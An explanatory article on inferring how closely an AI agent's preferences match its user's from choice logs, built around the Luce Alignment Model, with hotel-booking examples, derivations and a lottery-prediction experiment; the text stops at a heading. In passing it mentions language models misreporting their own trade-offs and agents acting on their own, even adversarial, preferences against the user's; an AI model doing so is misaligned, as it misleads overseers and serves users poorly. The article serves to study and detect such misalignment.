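# Identifying preference alignment between a human principal and a delegated agent from their choices

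## What choices can reveal about preferences

Identifying preference alignment from choices means using a record of what an AI agent chose on someone's behalf to work out how close the agent's preferences are to that person's. Suppose a user (the principal, in economics) asks an agent to book hotels, such as a room in Lisbon on Thursday, and the agent picks from the hotels on offer. After a year, an outside analyst gets a log of a few hundred bookings, which lists the hotels available each time and the one the agent booked. The analyst has never spoken to the user and can't see the agent's internals. Can the analyst tell whether the agent's preferences match the user's?

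Until recently, software for this kind of task ranked or filtered the options and left the final choice to a human, so the question of whose preferences an agent's choices carry out hardly came up. Suleymanov (2026) takes up this question for agents that make the final choice themselves, in *A Revealed Preference Framework for AI Alignment*, a preprint in economic theory. Suleymanov takes the agent's own preferences to be whatever would govern its choices if it were acting for nobody in particular, which doesn't require a view about whether an AI system has desires in any richer sense.

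### Revealed preference

If a traveller chooses the harbour hotel when the station hotel was available on the same terms, then, other things equal, the traveller prefers the harbour hotel. The American economist Paul Samuelson built a theory of consumer demand on inferences of this kind in 1938. According to Econlib's *Paul Anthony Samuelson*, he wanted to tell from a consumer's purchases alone whether a change in prices had left that consumer better off.

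Samuelson wanted to define preference in terms of choice and drop mental states altogether, "dropping off the last vestiges of the utility analysis" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences*, 2006). Economists kept his technique but mostly did not adopt his definition. According to the encyclopedia, the dominant view today is that preferences are mental rankings and choices are evidence of them. Under Samuelson's definition, a complete log of an AI agent's choices would settle what it prefers. But if choices are only evidence, someone reading the log could infer the wrong preference, for instance because the agent misjudged which hotel was quieter.

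One booking is weak evidence on either reading. People choose differently when they face the same options on different days, and so do language models, which usually produce their output by random sampling. So the analyst looks at repeated choices. A *menu* is the set of options available in one choice, and its *choice probabilities* are how often each option is picked, as a share of all choices, when the same menu is offered repeatedly.

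Treating choices as probabilistic is partly a way to accommodate noise, but it also gives the analyst more information. An agent that always booked the harbour hotel over the station hotel would reveal only a ranking. If it books the harbour hotel 75% of the time, the analyst can compare that frequency with the user's. The frequencies are meaningful only if the chooser's tastes stay constant while the analyst collects the data. Pooling an agent's bookings from before and after a model update, for example, would need some justification.

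### The Luce rule

To get from frequencies to preferences the analyst needs a rule connecting the two. The one that matters most here comes from the mathematical psychologist R. Duncan Luce, who published it in 1959. Give each option $x$ a positive number $u(x)$, its utility. The probability of choosing $x$ from a menu $S$ is then its share of the menu's total utility:

$$p(x,S) = \frac{u(x)}{\sum_{y \in S} u(y)}$$

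Suppose the harbour hotel has utility 3 and the station hotel has utility 1. When the menu has only those two, the harbour hotel gets 3/4 of the bookings and the station hotel gets 1/4. A second menu also includes an airport hotel with utility 4.

| Menu | Harbour (3) | Station (1) | Airport (4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harbour, station | 75% | 25% | not offered |
| Harbour, station, airport | 37.5% | 12.5% | 50% |
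| Harbour, airport | 42.9% | not offered | 57.1% |

The newcomer takes half the bookings, and takes them from the other two hotels in proportion, so the odds of harbour against station are 3 to 1 before and after. This holds for any Luce chooser, since the sum in the denominator cancels when one probability is divided by the other. Its name is *independence of irrelevant alternatives*, or IIA: for any two options $x$ and $y$, and any two menus $S$ and $T$ that both contain them,

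$$\frac{p(x,S)}{p(y,S)} = \frac{p(x,T)}{p(y,T)}$$

IIA is a strong condition, and it is easy to construct cases where it should fail. Suppose the third hotel is instead a twin of the harbour hotel, next door to it, with the same owner, the same rooms and the same utility of 3. The Luce rule predicts that the station hotel's share drops from 25% to about 14% (one in seven). A traveller who sees no difference between the twins would more plausibly split the harbour bookings evenly between them and still choose the station hotel 25% of the time. The odds of choosing the original harbour hotel over the station hotel would then fall from 3:1 to 1.5:1.

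Luce knew that his axiom left out similarity between options. According to an account of his work at Decision Science News, he never presented this deliberately simple theory as the correct one, but when it fails, an investigator can often see which assumption to repair. Such failures are also useful in the alignment problem, where they carry much of the information. An agent that sometimes follows one Luce rule and sometimes another will generally violate IIA, and the pattern of violations is evidence of this mixing.

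The analyst can recover utilities from choice probabilities by division. If the station hotel's utility is fixed at 1, the harbour hotel's utility is its choice probability divided by the station hotel's, in any menu that contains both. This gives 3, whether from 75/25 or 37.5/12.5. The same division gives 4 for the airport hotel. From these utilities, the analyst can predict the last row of the table without seeing any choices between the harbour and airport hotels, and can check the prediction if that menu comes up.

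Fixing the station hotel's utility at 1 was arbitrary, though. Utilities of 30, 10 and 40 produce the same table, as does any other common multiple, so the choice probabilities determine only the ratios. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's terms for measurement, this is a ratio scale, like length, where "three times as much" remains true when metres are converted to feet. Most attempts to measure strength of preference aim for a weaker interval scale, on which differences can be compared but ratios can't. The 3 to 1 is a ratio of choice odds, and the data don't show that the harbour hotel gives three times the satisfaction. Utility levels also can't be meaningfully compared across choosers, so an agent with utility 30 for the harbour hotel doesn't like it ten times as much as a user with utility 3. Under this rule, the agent has the same preferences as the user exactly when its utilities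 are a common positive multiple of the user's.

The rule also has practical limits. Because every utility is positive, the rule implies that every available option is sometimes chosen, but many real options never are. The classical results on when data fit the rule also assume choices from every possible menu, or at least from every pair of options, which real datasets seldom contain. Alós-Ferrer and Mihm (2024), in *A Characterization of the Luce Choice Rule for an Arbitrary Collection*, extend the theory to any collection of menus and allow for zero probabilities. They also note that the Luce rule is equivalent to the multinomial logit model, which is widely used in applied economics.

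### What "identified" means

An unknown quantity is *identified* if unlimited data of the kind the analyst collects would leave only one possible value for it. More formally, each setting of the unknowns generates a set of choice probabilities, and the unknowns are identified when no two settings generate the same probabilities. Under the Luce rule, the ratio of harbour to station utility is identified because a different ratio would produce different odds.

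A quantity is *partially identified* when the data narrow down its value without determining it. Suppose the log for the three-hotel menu records only "harbour" or "elsewhere", with 37.5% of bookings at the harbour hotel and 62.5% elsewhere. If the harbour hotel's utility is set to 3, the other two utilities must add up to 5, so the station hotel's utility lies somewhere between 0 and 5. More bookings recorded this way would not narrow that range, but if the analyst learns from another source that the station hotel is less popular than the third hotel, the upper limit falls to 2.5. In other cases, the possible values can be a couple of isolated points instead of a range.

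*Generic* identification is a weaker guarantee than full identification, but of a different sort. Suleymanov uses the standard definition, on which a result holds generically if it fails only on a set of parameter values of measure zero (roughly, a set so thin that a value drawn at random would almost surely miss it). For an example, let Ana and Ben share a travel account, and suppose the analyst already knows how each of them chooses between the harbour and station hotels. Ana picks the harbour hotel 75% of the time and Ben 25%. The account as a whole shows 60%. If Ana makes a share $s$ of the bookings, then

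$$0.75\,s + 0.25\,(1-s) = 0.60$$

and $s$ is 0.7. This works for any pair of habits except identical ones. If Ana and Ben both pick the harbour hotel 75% of the time, the account shows 75% whoever is doing the booking, and $s$ could be anything. Exact ties form a line in the square of possible habits, and a line has no area, so the share is generically identified.

A quantity that is generically identified can still fail to be identified in exceptional cases, and these can be the ones of most interest, such as two people with identical tastes. Cases near the exceptions are also difficult, because identification does not guarantee good *estimation*, which is about how precisely a finite log determines a quantity. If Ana's habit is 75% and Ben's is 25%, 1,000 bookings give an estimate of Ana's share with a standard error of about 0.03, which is fine. If Ben's habit is 74% instead, the share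 is still identified because the two habits differ, but the standard error is about 1.4. Since the share must lie between 0 and 1, the log effectively contains no information about who booked. Even the easy case needs more data than one might guess. A 75 to 25 split in 100 bookings is compatible, at the 95% level, with true odds from about 2 to 1 to about 5 to 1.

An identification result describes what an analyst could learn in the best case, with unlimited data of the same kind. If a quantity isn't identified, more of the same data won't identify it, and the analyst needs different data or further assumptions. Even when a quantity is identified, the analyst still has to estimate it from a finite sample.

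The assumptions need as much scrutiny as the data. In *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, Gabriel (2020) considers designing AI systems to follow revealed preferences, and raises a difficulty that the computer scientists Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell called degeneracy: for any observed behaviour, a large set of reward functions would make it optimal. (A reward function that values every outcome equally makes all behaviour optimal.) Gabriel doubts that anyone can choose among them without contestable assumptions about human rationality. The Luce rule avoids degeneracy by making such an assumption about exactly how utility determines choice frequency. If the assumption is wrong for the agent being studied, the division above still gives a number, but it may not describe the agent's preferences.

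### How this differs from other ways of checking an agent

Most alignment research uses other methods. Much of it tries to align a system while it is being built. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, for example, adjusts a model towards outputs that people rate highly. The analyst wants to know whether such attempts worked. Behavioural benchmarks test the finished system, but typically against an answer key that someone wrote in advance. For hotels, the only key is what the user likes, and Suleymanov notes that an agent may do well on evaluations for catastrophic or harmful behaviour and still choose badly for the person it serves. Interpretability research looks for a model's objectives in the structure of its neural network, which requires access to the network and a way of reading it. Asking the agent is easier, but language models misreport their own trade-offs.

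Revealed preference analysis needs only menus and choices, so someone with no access to the model can apply it. However, Gabriel observes that behaviour is informative only about the choices people actually face, which leaves out rare situations such as emergencies. An agent's log has the same limitation. A year of routine bookings provides little evidence of what the agent would do for a user stranded at midnight by a cancelled flight.

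How much the method can reveal depends on whose choices the analyst can see. Suleymanov distinguishes two settings for the Luce Alignment Model, in which the agent follows the user's Luce rule with some fixed probability and its own Luce rule otherwise. With *laboratory data*, the analyst has choice records for both the user and the agent, for instance because the user first chose from the same menus to give the agent examples to work from. With *field data*, the analyst has only the agent's choices, as in the hotel log.

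## Alignment, compliance and agreement in choices

Suppose the analyst has laboratory data in which the agent books each hotel from every menu exactly as often as the principal does. The agent may share the principal's preferences, or it may have quite different preferences but always set them aside and choose as the principal would. Suleymanov therefore distinguishes *alignment*, the similarity between the agent's own preferences and the principal's, from *compliance*, the probability that the agent follows the principal's preferences instead of its own.

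Agreement in choices is different from both alignment and compliance. Its usual measure is the *match rate*, the share of choices in which the agent and principal pick the same option. The match rate is easy to compute, but it is an unreliable measure of alignment because an agent with exactly the principal's preferences can have a lower match rate than an agent with different ones.

### The Luce Alignment Model

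The Luce Alignment Model (LAM) writes the agent's choice probabilities as a weighted average of two Luce rules:

$$\rho^{AI}(x,S)=\alpha\,\frac{u(x)}{u(S)}+(1-\alpha)\,\frac{v(x)}{v(S)}$$

Here $\rho^{AI}(x,S)$ is the agent's probability of choosing option $x$ from menu $S$, $u$ is the principal's utility, and $v$ is the agent's own utility. The totals $u(S)$ and $v(S)$ sum these utilities over the options in the menu. The first fraction is therefore the principal's choice probability, which Suleymanov writes $\rho^H(x,S)$. The second, $\rho^A(x,S)$, is the agent's choice probability when it acts without a principal. The weight $\alpha$, between 0 and 1, is compliance.

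The agent behaves as if it tossed a biased coin before each choice to decide which of the two rules to use, so the two utilities never mix within a single choice. If the agent instead averaged $u$ and $v$ into one utility and applied the Luce rule to it, its choices would satisfy IIA, and an observer could not tell from those choices alone that they reflected two sets of preferences.

The equation rests on strong assumptions. Compliance is the same in every menu, so an agent that defers about hotels but not about flights does not fit. When the agent defers, it follows the principal's true utility $u$, which excludes an agent that is willing to defer but is mistaken about what the principal likes. The analyst also never sees $\rho^A$, because the agent is always acting for somebody, so any conclusion about $v$ has to come from choices that the principal's preferences may also have influenced.

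### Five special cases

Let $x$ be the harbour hotel and $z$ the station hotel, with the same 3 to 1 odds as before, and let $y$ be a garden hotel in between. Scaled so that the harbour hotel has utility 1, the principal's utilities are $u = (1, 2/3, 1/3)$. Suleymanov lists five special cases of the model, in which $\lambda$ stands for any positive number:

| Case | Condition | How often the agent picks $x$ from $\{x,z\}$ |
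|---|---|---|
| Aligned | $v=\lambda u$ | 75%, at any compliance |
| Compliant | $\alpha=1$ | 75%, with any preferences of its own |
| Misaligned | $v\neq\lambda u$ for every $\lambda$ | depends on $v$ and $\alpha$ |
| Autonomous | $\alpha=0$ | depends on $v$ only |
| Adversarial | $v=\lambda/u$ | from 25% at $\alpha=0$ to 75% at $\alpha=1$ |

The cases overlap because some are conditions on preferences and others are conditions on compliance. An agent can be both misaligned and compliant. It can also be autonomous and aligned, in which case it ignores the principal completely but still chooses exactly as she would.

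The adversarial case is the most extreme kind of misalignment on the list. With only two options, dividing 1 by each utility reverses the odds, so when the choice is between the harbour and station hotels, an autonomous adversarial agent picks the station hotel as often as the principal picks the harbour hotel. If the adversarial agent complies half the time, the two tendencies cancel and it splits every pair of hotels 50/50. An analyst who offered only pairs would conclude that the agent had no preferences. With all three hotels on the menu, the tendencies no longer cancel exactly, and the agent picks the harbour, garden and station hotels 34.1%, 30.3% and 35.6% of the time, whereas an indifferent agent would pick each a third of the time.

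An agent can rank every option in the opposite order from the principal without being adversarial in this sense. The definition requires $v$ to be proportional to $(1, 3/2, 3)$. An agent with $v=(1,2,3)$ has the same reversed ranking but different ratios, so it is classified as misaligned. If the principal likes all the hotels equally, $1/u$ is proportional to $u$, so the adversarial agent is also aligned.

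### Two agents with the same record

Suppose two agents work for this principal. Agent A has the same preferences as her, $v=u$. Agent B has $v=(1,2,3)$, so if it acted on its own preferences, it would choose the station hotel over the harbour hotel three times out of four. Both agents are fully compliant, with $\alpha=1$.

Their records are identical to each other and to the principal's. Agent B's own utilities have a weight of zero in the equation, so they could be anything. For agent A the equation averages a number with itself, so compliance could be anything. Suleymanov proves the general result: when the agent's choice probabilities equal the principal's in every menu, the analyst can recover $u$ but cannot separately recover $v$ and $\alpha$. The data fit every compliance level combined with perfect alignment, and they also fit every possible $v$ combined with perfect compliance. More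 menus and more bookings leave all of these possibilities open. (If the two records differ anywhere, $\alpha$ and $v$ become recoverable.)

Now lower compliance to 0.9 for both agents. The table shows how often each chooser picks the first hotel listed in the menu.

| Menu | Principal | Agent A, $\alpha=0.9$ | Agent B, $\alpha=0.9$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| $\{x,z\}$ | 75% | 75% | 70% |
| $\{x,y\}$ | 60% | 60% | 57.3% |
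| $\{y,z\}$ | 66.7% | 66.7% | 64% |
| $\{x,y,z\}$ | 50% | 50% | 46.7% |

Agent A's choices are unchanged. Agent B now follows its own preferences one time in ten, so it picks the harbour hotel from $\{x,z\}$ with probability $0.9 \times 0.75 + 0.1 \times 0.25 = 0.70$.

Which agent the principal has therefore matters to her even while the records agree. Suleymanov argues that near perfect alignment, a small change in the agent's preferences probably makes little difference to her welfare, whatever its compliance, while near perfect compliance, a small drop in compliance can have large effects if the agent is badly misaligned. The asymmetry follows from the equation, in which the agent's choice probability differs from the principal's by $1-\alpha$ times the gap between their two rules. Suppose agent A's utilities drift slightly, to $(1, 0.7, 0.35)$. Even with no compliance, it would choose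 the harbour hotel over the station hotel 74.1% of the time, which is close to the principal's own rate. Agent B's gap on that menu is 50 percentage points, and only its compliance protects the principal from it. If an update made the agent give less weight to instructions, she would notice no change with A but might notice a large one with B.

A fall in compliance of 0.1 can change any choice probability by at most 10 percentage points, so it causes a large loss only if the choices that change matter a lot to the principal. Luce utilities don't measure how much they matter, since they record only choice odds. If a night at the station hotel makes the principal miss a meeting worth €400 to her, five extra station bookings in a hundred cost her an average of €20 per booking across the hundred. If the two hotels differ mainly in their breakfast, the same five bookings may not matter to her.

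### Telling an agent what one wants

Agents A and B know the principal's utilities exactly. A real agent has to learn them, either from what she tells it or from her past choices. In a 2026 experiment with about 266 subjects, researchers compared these two sources using choices between lotteries. Each subject made 13 choices in a first part and wrote instructions for an AI agent. The researchers then had Claude Opus 4.5, a language model from Anthropic, predict the subject's choices in a second part. In one version it was given only the 13 earlier choices, and in the other only the written instructions. The match rate was the share of second-part choices it predicted correctly, where random guessing would give 50%.

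| What the predictions used | Average match rate |
|---|---|
| Nothing about the subject | 65% |
| Two choices on easy questions | 68% |
| The subject's written instructions | 71% |
| A description that Claude wrote from the 13 choices | 73% |
| The 13 choices | 74% |
| A standard economic model of risk-taking, fitted to the 13 choices | 75% |

Choices outperformed written instructions by three points, a small but statistically significant gap (p < 0.001). Two choices were enough to match the instructions on average if they came from hard questions or from questions designed to expose departures from expected utility theory, the standard economic account of rational choice under risk. Two choices from easy questions were not enough, presumably because nearly everyone answers those questions the same way.

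The researchers attribute the gap to the subjects' instructions. When Claude wrote a description of each subject's preferences from the same 13 choices, predictions from that description did about as well as predictions from the choices themselves, so text can convey the information. Claude's descriptions averaged 1,546 characters, while the subjects' instructions averaged 239. The subjects used words like "highest" and "chance" far more often, while Claude used "expected" and "value".

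With no information about the subject, Claude matched 65% of choices. Written instructions raised that by six points, and the full set of choices raised it by nine, to 74%. It is striking that two choices helped as much as the written instructions, but this is partly because the instructions added little. Most of the 74% comes from what people have in common, so an analyst who saw only that figure could easily conclude that the agent knew this particular person.

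Subjects also chose which of the two agents would decide for them. Excluding those for whom the agents did equally well, 56% picked the agent that matched them better, which is not statistically distinguishable from chance. Although 82% picked an agent they expected to do at least as well as the other, their expectations were wrong. Those who delegated to the agent given their written instructions believed on average that it was more accurate, but the agent given their choices did better for them too. A principal's confidence in her agent is therefore weak evidence that it chooses as she would.

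The researchers repeated the analysis with OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and got similar match rates, with one difference relevant to compliance. When the agent had both the subject's instructions and her earlier choices, and the two favored different lotteries, Claude followed the instructions in 67% of cases and GPT-5.4 in 49%. The researchers suggest that the two companies' training methods may explain this, but the experiment did not test it. In LAM the principal has a single utility $u$ for the agent to defer to. In the experiment, two agents could both be deferring to the subject and still choose differently, because they infer her preferences from different evidence.

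The researchers treat the match rate as a measure of how well subjects communicate their preferences. This is narrower than a claim about alignment and fits the design better, because Claude's task was to predict the subject's choices, and the experiment does not show what Claude would have chosen for itself.

### What a match rate measures

Whether 74% is a good score depends on how often a subject would agree with herself. The principal in the hotel example picks the harbour hotel over the station hotel 75% of the time. If an agent with identical preferences chooses independently from the same menu, both pick the harbour hotel with probability $0.75 \times 0.75$ and both pick the station hotel with probability $0.25 \times 0.25$, so they match in 62.5% of choices. An agent that always picks the harbour hotel matches her in 75% (own calculation, as are the other match rates for the hotel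 example).

So the agent with the wrong preferences wins. If the principal picks the first of two options with probability $p$ and the agent with probability $q$, the match rate is

$$pq+(1-p)(1-q) = (1-p)+(2p-1)\,q$$

Whenever $p$ is above one half, the match rate rises with $q$ up to $q=1$, so an agent maximises it by finding the principal's favourite and always choosing it. LAM rules out an agent that never picks the station hotel, because all utilities are positive, but an agent whose odds are 99 to 1 against picking it comes close, with a match rate of 74.5%. If the principal is equally likely to choose either hotel, with $p$ at one half, the match rate is 50% for every agent and so gives no information about the agent.

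The score also differs little between agents A and B. At $\alpha=0.9$, agent A matches the principal in 62.5% of choices from $\{x,z\}$ and agent B in 60%, although B's own preferences are the opposite of the principal's. The menu has a much larger effect. Agent A's match rate is 52% on $\{x,y\}$ and 38.9% on the three-hotel menu, although its preferences are identical to the principal's throughout. An analyst could therefore raise or lower an agent's score just by changing the questions. The lottery experiment shows the same effect, as both kinds of agent had match rates of 95% or more on easy questions and 70% or less on the others.

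All these figures assume that the agent and principal choose independently. LAM describes how often each party picks an option, but not whether they pick it on the same occasions. If both choose the station hotel on rainy days, for example, they could match far more often than under independence, even with the same choice probabilities.

Agranov and Ortoleva (2015), in *Stochastic Choice and Preferences for Randomization*, asked 80 students at the University of California, Los Angeles to choose between the same lotteries several times, with other questions in between and no warning that questions would recur. Almost everyone was consistent when one lottery was clearly better, but on each of the four hard questions, between 39% and 51% of the students changed their answer at least once across three identical repetitions.

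These numbers give a rough idea of how often a perfect copy would match its principal. If a student picks one lottery with probability $p$ each time, independently, the chance of mixed answers over three repetitions is $3p(1-p)$, and the chance that two separate answers agree is $1-2p(1-p)$. Averaged over students, a 39% to 51% rate of mixed answers implies that a copy with identical preferences would match its principal in about 66% to 74% of hard choices (own calculation). In the 2026 experiment, Claude matched the subject's choices on 69% of hard questions and her instructions on 66%. The comparison is loose because the subjects and questions differ, but a 69% match rate could come either from an agent that has learned the subject's preferences almost perfectly and reproduces her variability, or from one that always picks the option it thinks she is more likely to choose and is often wrong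 about which one that is.

The same doubt applies to one of the experiment's findings about people. Subjects whose first-part choices departed from expected utility theory more often were harder to match. Each departure lowered the match rate by 4.1 percentage points for the agent with written instructions and 2.6 for the agent with choices. The researchers took this as a sign of less effective communication. But Agranov and Ortoleva found that people who violate expected utility theory in this way also tend to give different answers when a question recurs, which would make them harder for any agent to match, however well they communicated. That wouldn't explain the whole pattern, since it is not obvious why inconsistency alone should affect the agent with written instructions more.

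One repair is to divide the agent's score by the principal's own consistency. *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People* (2024) does this for language-model agents that simulate 1,052 real people from interviews about their lives. The agents reproduced participants' answers on the General Social Survey, a long-running American opinion survey, 85% as accurately as the participants reproduced their own answers two weeks later. Dividing by consistency makes scores on easy and hard questions more comparable and keeps analysts from blaming the agent for the principal's inconsistency. But an agent can still raise its score by always picking the principal's favourite. In the hotel example, the principal agrees with herself 62.5% of the time, so an agent with her preferences scores 100%, while the agent that always books the harbour hotel scores 120%.

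The agent that always books the harbour hotel may serve her better than one that copies her mix of choices, depending on why she books the station hotel a quarter of the time. Agranov and Ortoleva (2022), in *Revealed Preferences for Randomization*, describe three explanations for such variation and note that conclusions about welfare differ greatly between them. If she always prefers the harbour hotel and sometimes makes a mistake, the agent that never books the station hotel improves on her own choices, while the copy repeats her mistakes. If her preferences change from day to day, neither agent serves her well unless it can tell which hotel she prefers that day. If she wants variety, or is unsure and prefers to hedge, the copy gives her the mixture she wants.

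The last possibility is more common than it may sound. In their earlier experiment, Agranov and Ortoleva also asked questions three times in a row and told the students so. Even then, 71% gave different answers to the same question at least once, and most of them, when asked why, said they had done it deliberately, often to hedge. 29% of the students paid a small fee on at least one question to have a computer toss a coin for them. These were lotteries for small sums, so the results may not apply to hotel bookings, but for choices like these it would be a mistake to treat every departure from the favourite as an error for the agent to correct.

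An analyst who has repeated choices can compare choice frequencies instead of counting matches. On $\{x,z\}$, the principal and the agent with her preferences each book the harbour hotel 75% of the time, while the agent that always books it does so 100% of the time. Comparing frequencies therefore correctly ranks the first agent as better aligned with her. It still can't distinguish agents A and B at full compliance, since both book the harbour hotel exactly as often as she does.

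## When both parties' choices are observed

In laboratory data, the analyst observes both the principal's and the agent's choices from the same menus. Suleymanov gives an example with three options, which can again be the harbour hotel $x$, the garden hotel $y$ and the station hotel $z$. The principal has the same utilities as before, $u=(1,2/3,1/3)$. The table shows the share of choices each hotel receives.

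| Menu | Principal: $x$ | $y$ | $z$ | Agent: $x$ | $y$ | $z$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $\{x,y,z\}$ | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/6 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| $\{x,y\}$ | 3/5 | 2/5 | – | 7/15 | 8/15 | – |
| $\{x,z\}$ | 3/4 | – | 1/4 | 1/2 | – | 1/2 |
| $\{y,z\}$ | – | 2/3 | 1/3 | – | 8/15 | 7/15 |

With all three hotels on offer, the agent looks indifferent. Without the station hotel, it favours the garden hotel over the harbour hotel by 8 to 7. The principal's odds between those two hotels are 3 to 2 in both menus, as the Luce rule requires. The agent's odds change, so its record violates IIA. The analyst can use the size of that violation and the principal's record to work out how often the agent defers and what it would choose on its own.

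### Why a mixture of two Luce rules violates IIA

Suleymanov proves that under LAM the agent's choices violate IIA exactly when $\alpha$ lies strictly between 0 and 1 and $v$ is not a multiple of $u$. (There must be at least three options, since with two there is only one menu to choose from.)

One direction is easy to prove. If $\alpha$ is 0 or 1, the agent follows a single Luce rule. If $v$ is a multiple of $u$, the agent's two rules give identical probabilities, so averaging them changes nothing. In both cases the agent is a Luce chooser, so IIA holds.

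For the other direction, write out the agent's odds between $x$ and $y$ in a menu $S$ and multiply the top and bottom by $u(S)$:

$$\frac{\rho^{AI}(x,S)}{\rho^{AI}(y,S)}=\frac{\alpha\,u(x)+(1-\alpha)\,r(S)\,v(x)}{\alpha\,u(y)+(1-\alpha)\,r(S)\,v(y)},\qquad r(S)=\frac{u(S)}{v(S)}$$

The menu affects these odds only through $r(S)$, the principal's total utility for the menu divided by the agent's. As $r(S)$ rises, the odds move from the principal's towards the agent's, $v(x)/v(y)$. So if the principal's own odds between $x$ and $y$ differ from the agent's, the observed odds differ across any two menus with different values of $r$.

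If $v$ is not a multiple of $u$, the analyst can always find such a violation. Some two options, $x$ and $y$, must have different ratios of $u$ to $v$. Let $z$ be any third option. The value of $r$ for the menu $\{x,y\}$ lies strictly between the ratios of $x$ and $y$. Adding $z$ changes $r$, and with it the odds between $x$ and $y$, unless $z$'s ratio equals $r(\{x,y\})$. In that case $z$'s ratio lies strictly between the other two. Since $y$'s ratio is then outside the range from $x$'s to $z$'s, adding $y$ to $\{x,z\}$ must change $r$, and with it the odds between $x$ and $z$.

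The agent in the table is agent B from the previous section, whose own utilities are $v=(1,2,3)$, with its compliance lowered to one half. When only the harbour and garden hotels are on offer, it makes half of its bookings by deferring to the principal. If the station hotel is also on offer, it takes a sixth of the deferred bookings and half of the agent's own, because the agent likes it much more than the principal does. Deferred bookings then make up five eighths of those that still go to the harbour or garden hotel (own calculation), so the odds between those two hotels move towards the principal's, from 7:8 to 1:1.

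Under LAM, then, a single violation of IIA rules out full compliance, zero compliance and perfect alignment all at once.

### Recovering compliance

The first of the three recovery steps is the division described earlier. With the harbour hotel's utility set to 1, the principal's choice probabilities give utilities of 2/3 for the garden hotel and 1/3 for the station hotel.

The second step is to find $\alpha$, which determines how much to subtract from the agent's record to remove the principal's contribution. One menu isn't enough to identify it. On the three-hotel menu, the agent could have zero compliance and be truly indifferent, or it could have a compliance of 1/2 and choose the hotels 1/6, 1/3 and 1/2 of the time when acting for itself. Any compliance below 2/3 leaves positive probabilities for the agent's own choices.

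The other menus narrow this down, because the agent's own choices must follow a Luce rule, which keeps the odds between two hotels the same on every menu. If the analyst guesses $\alpha=1/4$ and subtracts a quarter of the principal's probabilities from the agent's, the remainder has harbour-to-garden odds of 5:6 on the three-hotel menu and 19:26 on the two-hotel menu, so the guess is wrong. With $\alpha=1/2$, the odds are 1:2 on both. Compliance is therefore the share of the principal's probabilities that must be subtracted for the remainder to satisfy IIA.

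Suleymanov gives a formula that replaces this trial and error. It uses two measures of how far choice odds vary between menus. For options $x$ and $y$ that both appear in menus $S$ and $T$, the *own instability* of a choice record $\rho$ is

$$\Delta_{xy}(S,T\mid\rho)=\rho(x,S)\,\rho(y,T)-\rho(y,S)\,\rho(x,T)$$

This is zero when the odds between $x$ and $y$ are the same in both menus. If it is positive, using the odds in $S$ to predict choices in $T$ would overestimate $x$ relative to $y$.

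The second measure makes the same kind of prediction across two records $\rho$ and $\rho'$. The *cross instability* uses odds from $\rho$ in menu $S$ to predict $\rho'$ in menu $T$:

$$\Gamma_{xy}(S,T\mid\rho,\rho')=\rho(x,S)\,\rho'(y,T)-\rho(y,S)\,\rho'(x,T)$$

The *composite instability* adds the predictions in both directions:

$$\Phi_{xy}(S,T\mid\rho,\rho')=\Gamma_{xy}(S,T\mid\rho,\rho')+\Gamma_{xy}(S,T\mid\rho',\rho)$$

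To get compliance from these, substitute $\rho^{AI}=\alpha\rho^H+(1-\alpha)\rho^A$ into the agent's own instability and multiply out:

$$\Delta(\rho^{AI})=\alpha^2\Delta(\rho^H)+(1-\alpha)^2\Delta(\rho^A)+\alpha(1-\alpha)\,\Phi(\rho^H,\rho^A)$$

(The options and menus are the same throughout, so the subscripts can go.) Both $\rho^H$ and $\rho^A$ are Luce rules, whose own instability is zero, which leaves

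$$\Delta(\rho^{AI})=\alpha(1-\alpha)\,\Phi(\rho^H,\rho^A)$$

The same substitution in the composite instability of the agent's and principal's records gives $2\alpha\Delta(\rho^H)+(1-\alpha)\Phi(\rho^H,\rho^A)$. Its first term is again zero, so

$$\Phi(\rho^{AI},\rho^H)=(1-\alpha)\,\Phi(\rho^H,\rho^A)$$

The analyst can't compute $\Phi(\rho^H,\rho^A)$, because it involves what the agent would choose without a principal. But it appears in both equations and cancels when one is divided by the other:

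$$\alpha=\frac{\Delta(\rho^{AI})}{\Phi(\rho^{AI},\rho^H)}$$

Whenever the agent's odds differ between $S$ and $T$, the denominator is not zero, so the ratio is well defined.

The agent's own instability does not measure compliance by itself. $\Delta$ contains the factor $\alpha(1-\alpha)$, so it is the same for an agent that defers 10% of the time as for one with the same preferences that defers 90% of the time. The composite instability distinguishes the two agents because it is nine times as large for the first.

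### The example in numbers

Let $S$ be the three-hotel menu and $T=\{x,y\}$, and compare the harbour and garden hotels. The agent's own instability is

$$\Delta=\frac13\cdot\frac{8}{15}-\frac13\cdot\frac{7}{15}=\frac{1}{45}$$

For the composite instability, the agent's odds in $S$ predict the principal's choices in $T$, and the principal's odds in $S$ predict the agent's choices in $T$:

$$\Phi=\left(\frac13\cdot\frac25-\frac13\cdot\frac35\right)+\left(\frac12\cdot\frac{8}{15}-\frac13\cdot\frac{7}{15}\right)=-\frac{1}{15}+\frac19=\frac{2}{45}$$

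Dividing gives $\alpha=1/2$. The garden and station hotels, compared across the three-hotel menu and $\{y,z\}$, give $-1/45$ divided by $-2/45$, which is 1/2 again.

The harbour and station hotels don't provide an answer because $\Delta$ and $\Phi$ are both zero. $\Delta$ is zero because the agent chooses the two hotels equally often whether or not the garden hotel is on offer. The two parties disagree strongly about these hotels, with odds of 3 to 1 for the principal and 1 to 3 for the agent, but adding the garden hotel doesn't change $r$ because its utility ratio matches that of the pair. The principal's total utility for $\{x,z\}$ is 4/3 and the agent's is 4, a ratio of 1/3, and their utilities for the garden hotel are $2/3$ and 2, which is the same ratio. The proof had to work around this coincidence. An analyst who tested only this pair would find no violation and might wrongly conclude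 that the agent follows a single Luce rule.

The third step is to recover $v$. Removing the principal's half from the agent's record and rescaling gives the agent's own choice probabilities:

$$\rho^A=\frac{\rho^{AI}-\alpha\,\rho^H}{1-\alpha}$$

| Menu | Agent alone: $x$ | $y$ | $z$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| $\{x,y,z\}$ | 1/6 | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| $\{x,y\}$ | 1/3 | 2/3 | – |
| $\{x,z\}$ | 1/4 | – | 3/4 |
| $\{y,z\}$ | – | 2/5 | 3/5 |

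Every row fits $v=(1,2,3)$, so an agent that seemed indifferent on the full menu ranks the hotels in the opposite order from the principal and defers to her half the time.

### What the two records determine

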